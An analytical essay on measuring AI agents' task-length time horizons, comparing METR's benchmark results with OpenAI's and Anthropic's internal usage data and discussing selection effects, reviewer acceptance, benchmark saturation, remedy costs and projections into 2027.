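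The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about a fifth of METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the real gap is probably larger, because OpenAI's researchers presumably had newer models by October. The contrast is sharper in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a benchmark horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra). With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies about 77% success on three-hour tasks, and the interval's lower bound implies 62%. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of about that length, though they presumably ran OpenAI's own models rather than Claude.

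The two measurements may define human time differently. METR's times are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on one small set of issues. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for a researcher who already knew the code, that difference alone could explain a fivefold gap.

#### The gap at 80% success

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success and found a much bigger difference. He estimated METR horizons for the relevant models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal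 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, reasonably close to the 16 minutes above.

Naam's larger ratios are less reliable than the general point. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from other benchmarks and is well above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. The 80% horizon is also the figure most easily distorted by requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Real users ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or abandon a task because their plans change. If a fifth of the requests in OpenAI's data were of this kind, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes, which is much longer but would still leave most of the gap Naam reports between benchmarks and actual use.

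Naam argues that real-world progress is also much slower than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's figures support this at 80% success, where the horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, doubling about every five months, close to METR's recent trend of about four. The two results differ because the curve of success against task length became flatter, which a change in what researchers delegate could have caused.

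### How delegation changes the curve

Usage data include only the tasks that people chose to give to an agent, whereas in a benchmark the evaluator picks the tasks and every agent attempts all of them.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks of each length. Its agent completes 90% of the routine tasks and 10% of the awkward ones, and longer tasks are more often awkward. The team delegates every routine task to the agent, but it has learned to recognise most of the awkward ones and delegates only 20 of them at each length.

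| Human time | Routine tasks | Awkward tasks | Success if the agent did all 100 | Tasks handed over | Success on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 20 | 74% | 100 | 74% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 40 | 58% | 80 | 70% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 60 | 42% | 60 | 63% |
| 8 hours | 20 | 80 | 26% | 40 | 50% |

Across all the team's work, the agent's 50% horizon is a little under three hours. The horizon in the usage data is eight hours because people choose carefully which long tasks to delegate. If the team had delegated every task in the first month and learned to choose among them by the sixth, the horizon in its records would have risen rapidly even though the agent hadn't changed.

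OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better choices of task could both have contributed to the rise from 23% to 46%, because its researchers delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March. The mix has shifted towards some work that agents do well. OpenAI found notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring runs, the category with the 79% success rate. In a hypothetical band containing only monitoring and inference code, raising monitoring's share from 20% to 40% would lift average success from 36% to 47% with no change in the agent.

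Selection can also lower the measured success rate, because people may do the easy jobs themselves and turn to an agent when they are stuck. OpenAI's researchers increasingly ask agents to troubleshoot internal infrastructure, and several teams that used to hold office hours for such problems reported falling attendance. Over the year, researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each band became harder too, the agents improved by more than the table shows. Selection alone would have to be very strong to double the success rate in seven months, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

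An organisation can reduce this problem in its own data by listing tasks before anyone decides who will do them, then assigning a random sample to agents. Even a few dozen such tasks would be a useful check on several thousand sessions in which people chose what to delegate. The organisation could also ask people to predict whether the agent will succeed. If their predictions become more accurate over time, part of any rise in success probably comes from better delegation.

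METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants did not choose their task. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design compares models fairly and lets people correct the agent as they normally would. It can't show how success changes with task length because there is only one task. Making a script faster is also an unusually easy goal to measure.

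### Help from the user

A user who sees an agent searching the wrong folder can correct it, and the task may still succeed. On METR's tasks, an agent that makes the same mistake has to notice it without help. Whether agents appear more or less successful in actual use than on a benchmark therefore depends on how the evaluator counts tasks that needed help.

OpenAI's headline figures include only successes without intervention, which makes them closer to benchmark results. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one intervention. If the two reports counted in the same way, March's 13% success rate without intervention would rise to more than 26% for the same agents once successes with intervention were included.

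Neither rule is quite fair to the agent. Some corrections supply information that the original request should have included, as a benchmark instruction would have. Some users interrupt an agent that would have found its own mistake, or change their minds halfway. But other corrections prevent a failure. A more informative report would separate these cases, for example by recording whether the user added a requirement, answered the agent's question or pointed out an error.

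Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Share of delegated tasks that succeed | Share of research and development work that Claude leads |
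| Role of human time | Sorts tasks into bands | Gives longer tasks more weight |
| Human involvement | No intervention | Supervision allowed |
| Who judges | An AI classifier | Partly Claude itself |

Weighting tasks by time makes a large difference. If Claude led one eight-hour task and people led eight one-hour tasks, Claude led half of the work by time but only one task in nine. The index can also rise because staff let Claude lead more often, even if its success rate stays the same. The index is a reasonable measure of how much work has moved to the model, but it can't be converted into a success curve or compared with METR's horizon. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

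### Messy tasks and human review

METR found evidence that agents do worse when tasks are more like ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors" that distinguish METR's tasks from difficult real ones and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. They then compared models' results on the messier and cleaner halves, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier tasks.

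A messy version of the log task might read, "The website has been unreliable since yesterday. Can you find out why?" The agent would have to decide which logs matter while new errors are still arriving. It might need to ask a colleague about a recent change, and restarting the wrong service could make things worse. Almost none of these difficulties arise when the instruction names a folder, a search string and an output file.

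The 30% figure describes models available by March 2025, and current ones would do much better. Comparing the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks also can't isolate the effect of messiness if the messier tasks are longer. Even if every task were clean, a model with a one-hour horizon and METR's usual slope would pass only about 23% of four-hour tasks. A fair comparison would use messy and clean tasks of the same length.

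Automatic scoring can also miss weaknesses in agents' work. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work holistically instead of algorithmically. A test suite checks whether a new feature works, but a reviewer may also reject code that breaks the project's conventions, lacks documentation or will be hard to maintain. Similar problems appear in actual use. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. Tests can also miss plain errors, as Lu and colleagues found with SWE-Bench Pro.

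The effect on a time horizon can be much larger than the share of rejected work suggests. GPT-5's curve from 2025, with a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.56, works as an illustration. Suppose reviewers accept the same fraction of passing solutions at every task length. For half of all attempts to be acceptable, the pass rate has to be 50% divided by that fraction:

| Share of passing solutions that reviewers accept | Pass rate needed | 50% horizon after review |
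|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 62.5% | 73 minutes |
| 60% | 83.3% | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 100% | None |

The horizon falls by almost half if reviewers reject one passing solution in five, and it disappears if they reject half, because even a perfect pass rate would then leave only half of the work acceptable. These acceptance rates are invented, and reviewers might well be stricter with longer pieces of work. An evaluator can measure the real rate by asking the people who would use the results to review 50 passing runs. Mixing in some unlabeled human solutions provides a baseline, since reviewers reject people's work too.

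### The case against METR's tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He starts from five ways that Kwa and colleagues themselves say METR's tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every METR task, and none of the tasks involves working with or against other agents. Few limit resources such as money or time, and few punish a single mistake severely. A task's environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

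All five tend to make METR's tasks easier than real work. Witkin therefore thinks METR should have made the results on the messier half of its tasks its main finding, because those tasks are the closest to what software engineers do. On this view, the public has mistaken the familiar chart, which measures the length of contrived tasks, for a measure of the length of real jobs.

He also objects to the human times and the task collection. He estimates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Public solutions existed for about a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection, and models may have trained on them.

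The claim about pay is weaker than it looks because METR also paid the fastest successful person a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus would be $300. Someone with a one-in-three chance of winning it would give up $100 on average by no longer competing for it, and would earn $75 for an extra hour of work. The incentives could therefore have made people faster or slower. As for public solutions, Barry later found that leaving out public tasks made little difference for most models but a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6.

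METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but it accepts much of the argument about realism. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. Its main defence, which Witkin quotes from the original paper, is that the trend matters more than the level. On this argument, even if the horizons were ten times too long, the trend would still lead to agents that can do days or weeks of software work within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which would delay each milestone by about 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

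This is a good answer if the error is constant, but Witkin replies that it may not be. Using specialists might shorten long tasks the most, which would compress the range of task lengths and make progress look slower. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis couldn't test for that kind of error.

How developers train models gives a better reason to doubt that the gap is constant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Benchmark tasks also need automatic scoring, so models could improve faster on benchmarks than on work that requires judgment. When models designed evaluations as part of METR's newest tasks, its staff considered none of them useful, which gives this idea some support.

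Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of somebody's job, and OpenAI's figures support him. But the chart still has value, contrary to his conclusion. In the same figures, success rates fall as tasks get longer, at a rate close to METR's usual slope, and they rose quickly over seven months. A horizon can therefore help a company predict that a new model will do better than the last one and that longer jobs will fail more often, but the company has to try some of its own three-hour jobs to find out how often they will succeed.

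## Keeping the measure useful as agents outgrow the tasks

An evaluator can estimate an agent's time horizon only while the agent still fails a good share of the longest tasks. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the benchmark is saturated, and there are too few failures to locate the task length at which success drops to 50%. METR's tasks came close to this point in early 2026. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it had to estimate most of their lengths instead of timing people as they completed them.

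### Why saturation makes a horizon vague

METR's January 2026 collection has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. Suppose for simplicity that all 31 take 16 hours, and that an agent's odds of success fall at METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling of length. The curve then predicts these results:

| True 50% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks | Expected passes out of 31 |
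|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 44% | 14 |
| 24 hours | 59% | 18 |
| 48 hours | 72% | 22 |
| 96 hours | 83% | 26 |
| 192 hours | 90% | 28 |

An agent with a 192-hour horizon would solve about two more tasks than one with a 96-hour horizon. Luck could easily produce that difference, and two tasks with faulty tests could hide it.

The problem first became clear with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap that would take over a year to close even if horizons doubled every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12 hours literally. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also added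 the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The cause is the original design. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the first horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough when the best model had a horizon of one hour.

An evaluator with a saturated benchmark can still report a lower bound. "At least five hours" was a much safer statement about Claude Opus 4.6 than "12 hours", because METR had many tasks near five hours and few above 12.

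#### How a few tasks can decide the estimate

When an agent's horizon is near the end of the collection, a handful of tasks can move it by hours. Barry, in his note for METR, compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that the older model didn't always pass. Four of the six were RE-Bench research problems, which METR treats as eight-hour tasks:

| RE-Bench problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
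|---|---|---|
| nanogpt_chat_rl | 0% | 100% |
| rust_codecontests_inference | 25% | 100% |
| small_scaling_law | 25% | 86% |
| fix_embedding | 50% | 100% |

The average on these four rose from 25% to about 97%. They are optimisation problems, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. They were also largely responsible for the 40% drop in its horizon when Barry left out the public tasks. If METR had happened to choose long tasks of another kind, it might have reported seven hours from the start.

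An evaluator can check whether the time horizon depends heavily on one family of tasks by removing each family in turn and recalculating. If removing one family changes the result by several hours, the report should name that family, because the horizon then partly measures how well the agent does that kind of work.

### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR revised its collection in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The revision left the long-run trend alone but made recent progress look faster:

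| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun any model from before 2023, so both calculations use the same old estimates for the earliest models. Some agreement in the first row is therefore expected.

The lower rows changed because the new tasks moved older models' horizons down and newer models' horizons up. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5, which came out 21 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214. Taking only these two models:

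```
original tasks:     log2(138 / 8.5) = 4.0 doublings, or 5.2 months each
larger collection:  log2(214 / 3.6) = 5.9 doublings, or 3.6 months each
```

Neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A doubling time therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models, and an interval calculated from one set of tasks doesn't show how much choosing the tasks differently would change the doubling time.

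The estimated doubling time also depends on the dates chosen. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with about 210 days historically. Both recent figures are longer than METR's later estimates for the whole period since 2024, presumably in large part because strong models came out in late 2025.

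Growth probably did speed up, because other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML, didn't accelerate in the same way, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. The speed-up may therefore be smaller for work that is harder to check.

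### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new collection of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range of roughly fivefold to fiftyfold.

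Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, that horizon is longer than any task in the January collection. But the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

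This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11.3 hours METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which came from the old tasks. The January revision alone had changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The best horizon appears to have more than tripled within months, but only running both models on the same tasks would show how much of that increase is real.

The update also includes weaker results for models, which did worse on costlier tasks and had trouble with tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still found no model's design useful, so the bar was presumably lower than what METR would need to use a design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

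There are too few judgment tasks to establish a separate trend. Going from clearly below a bar to just above it in a year is substantial progress, but grades like these don't measure how much further a model has to go. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, the 3.6-month figure applies to work whose result a program can check.

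### What the remedies cost

#### Longer tasks and timed people

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy, and timing people on them is the most expensive part. At the rate of $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost about $23,000 and yield two usable times if half the attempts fail, as in METR's original data. Thirty such tasks would cost about $690,000, nearly twice as much as all the human attempts for METR's first collection. Thirty 200-hour tasks would cost about $3.4 million, and each attempt would take someone five weeks.

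The tasks are also hard to write. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to produce. The commenter expects tasks to become exponentially harder to make and time as they get longer, and the results to become less valid.

One reason to doubt that the measure stays valid for very long tasks is that METR's times describe people who start with little context. Someone who has worked on a system for 150 hours is no longer a newcomer, so the last 50 hours of a 200-hour task measure something different from a fresh 50-hour task. People also seldom work alone for the five weeks a 200-hour task would take without asking a colleague or revising the goal.

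#### Estimated lengths

Estimates are far cheaper. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January collection.

Barry compared estimates with later timed attempts on tasks where METR had both. 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single successful attempts were within a factor of three. By his figures, one timed success is about as informative as 1.8 independent estimates. Since one 40-hour attempt costs over $5,000, asking several experts for separate estimates looks like much better value.

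The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the experts' estimates are independent. Experts who have never seen anyone do a week-long task may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers wouldn't correct the error. Barry's comparison also relies mostly on shorter tasks, because METR had few measured times for the long ones.

Even random errors in estimates of task length distort the long end of the range. Suppose most long tasks really take 8 to 15 hours, and estimates are often off by a factor of two or more. Many tasks labeled 30 hours will then be shorter than their label, and an agent that passes them will get credit for longer work than it did.

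Barry tried to measure this effect with a technique called SIMEX. He added random errors of known size to the task lengths, recalculated the horizon many times, and saw how much it rose as the errors grew. He then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone.

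The method is rough. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. In a simpler check, he treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so the long horizons don't depend entirely on a few greatly overestimated tasks. But if a collection has many more estimated lengths, the main result should correct for this bias.

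#### Partial credit

Partial credit separates runs that nearly succeed from runs that fail early, so an evaluator can learn more from a few expensive tasks. It can't help with a benchmark that agents already complete in full.

Most of the extra work falls to the task's author, who has to divide the task into stages and decide what each stage is worth. An evaluator still needs the strict pass rate to calculate a horizon.

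Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always passes the four RE-Bench problems above, but the graded scores behind those passes could still distinguish it from a better model. However, it is hard to assign a human time to a score that no one in the timed group reached.

#### Human grading

People have to grade judgment tasks, which costs money every time a new model appears, while automatic tests cost almost nothing to run again. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every submission, grading 20 submissions from one model takes 40 hours, a full working week for one person.

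Graders may also become stricter or more lenient as they get used to better work. An evaluator can check for this by saving older models' submissions and mixing a few into each new batch without labels. If the old work gets lower grades than it did before, the graders have become stricter.

#### Indices without human time

When a benchmark in a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index saturates, the index's makers can add a harder one and use models that have taken both to link the old scores to the new. An index also doesn't require timing people on the tasks, which is the largest cost. But a manager can't tell from a ten-point gain what the model can now do.

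Converting the index back into hours brings back the original problem, because the conversion depends on a relationship between index and horizon that METR's old tasks could establish only for weaker models. With METR's usual slope, Naam's converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, three times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week.

#### Which remedies preserve comparison

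| Remedy | Comparison with older results |
|---|---|
| Longer tasks with timed people | Hours keep their meaning, but older models need new runs |
| Longer tasks with estimated lengths | The same, unless the estimates lean in one direction |
| Partial credit | Survives if the evaluator also reports strict success |
| Human grading | Needs older models' work in the same batches |
| Combined index | Keeps the order of models but loses the human-time scale |

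Older models can be hard to rerun. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold. An evaluator who expects to add longer tasks later should keep access to a few older models where the licence allows it, and run every current model on new tasks as soon as those tasks are ready.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. METR changed both its tasks and its harness in the same revision, so it ran five models on the original tasks under both harnesses to tell how much of the change in horizons came from the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old harness.

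### How far the trend can be extended

Kinniment and colleagues give a naive projection of 200 hours by July 2027. The arithmetic is simple. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, eight months of growth at the central estimate and at the two ends of its interval gives:

```
doubling every 3.6 months:  40 × 2^(8 / 3.6) = 187 hours
doubling every 4.9 months:  40 × 2^(8 / 4.9) = 124 hours
doubling every 2.1 months:  40 × 2^(8 / 2.1) = 561 hours
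```

If the starting point is wrong by a factor of two, all three results are wrong by the same factor. Even if the projection is correct, agents would have only a 50% chance of completing a five-week task. With the usual slope, their 80% horizon would be about 40 hours.

The projection assumes that horizons keep growing at a constant exponential rate. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which curves upwards faster, using models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR didn't use an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential and the data can't show where it would level off, so the exponential's good fit is no evidence that growth won't slow.

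A second assumption is that going from 40-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks is about as hard as earlier fivefold increases. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of shorter task lengths where this kind of assumption fails, and nobody has comparable data beyond 30 hours. The next doublings could come quickly if week-long tasks are mostly collections of day-long ones, but they could take much longer if week-long tasks depend on judgment about what to do next.

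AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 3.6-month estimate may already include part of the speed-up, so simply halving it would be a mistake.

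Growth could instead slow if developers run out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown. If the doubling time returned to seven months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to only about 88 hours by July.

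Past forecasts are a reason to give wide ranges. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the task length agents would reach by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A task length of one working week in November is close to the top of that January range. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She pointed out that agents had already built, though imperfectly, a browser and a C compiler, which are very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

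Researchers who measure time horizons for answers given without written reasoning were further off in their forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they expected these horizons to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Their tasks were nearly saturated too, so the range they were more confident in was wide, from 8 minutes to an hour.

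Forecasts of faster progress have also been wrong. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt described arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

METR may find it hard to tell in July 2027 whether its projection was right. A first check could use 40-hour tasks instead of 200-hour ones, since a 200-hour horizon implies about 80% success on them and an 88-hour horizon implies about 66%. On 30 such tasks, that is a difference between 24 passes and 20, which could be due to chance. A hundred tasks would distinguish the two horizons much better, but timing four people on each would cost about $2.3 million.
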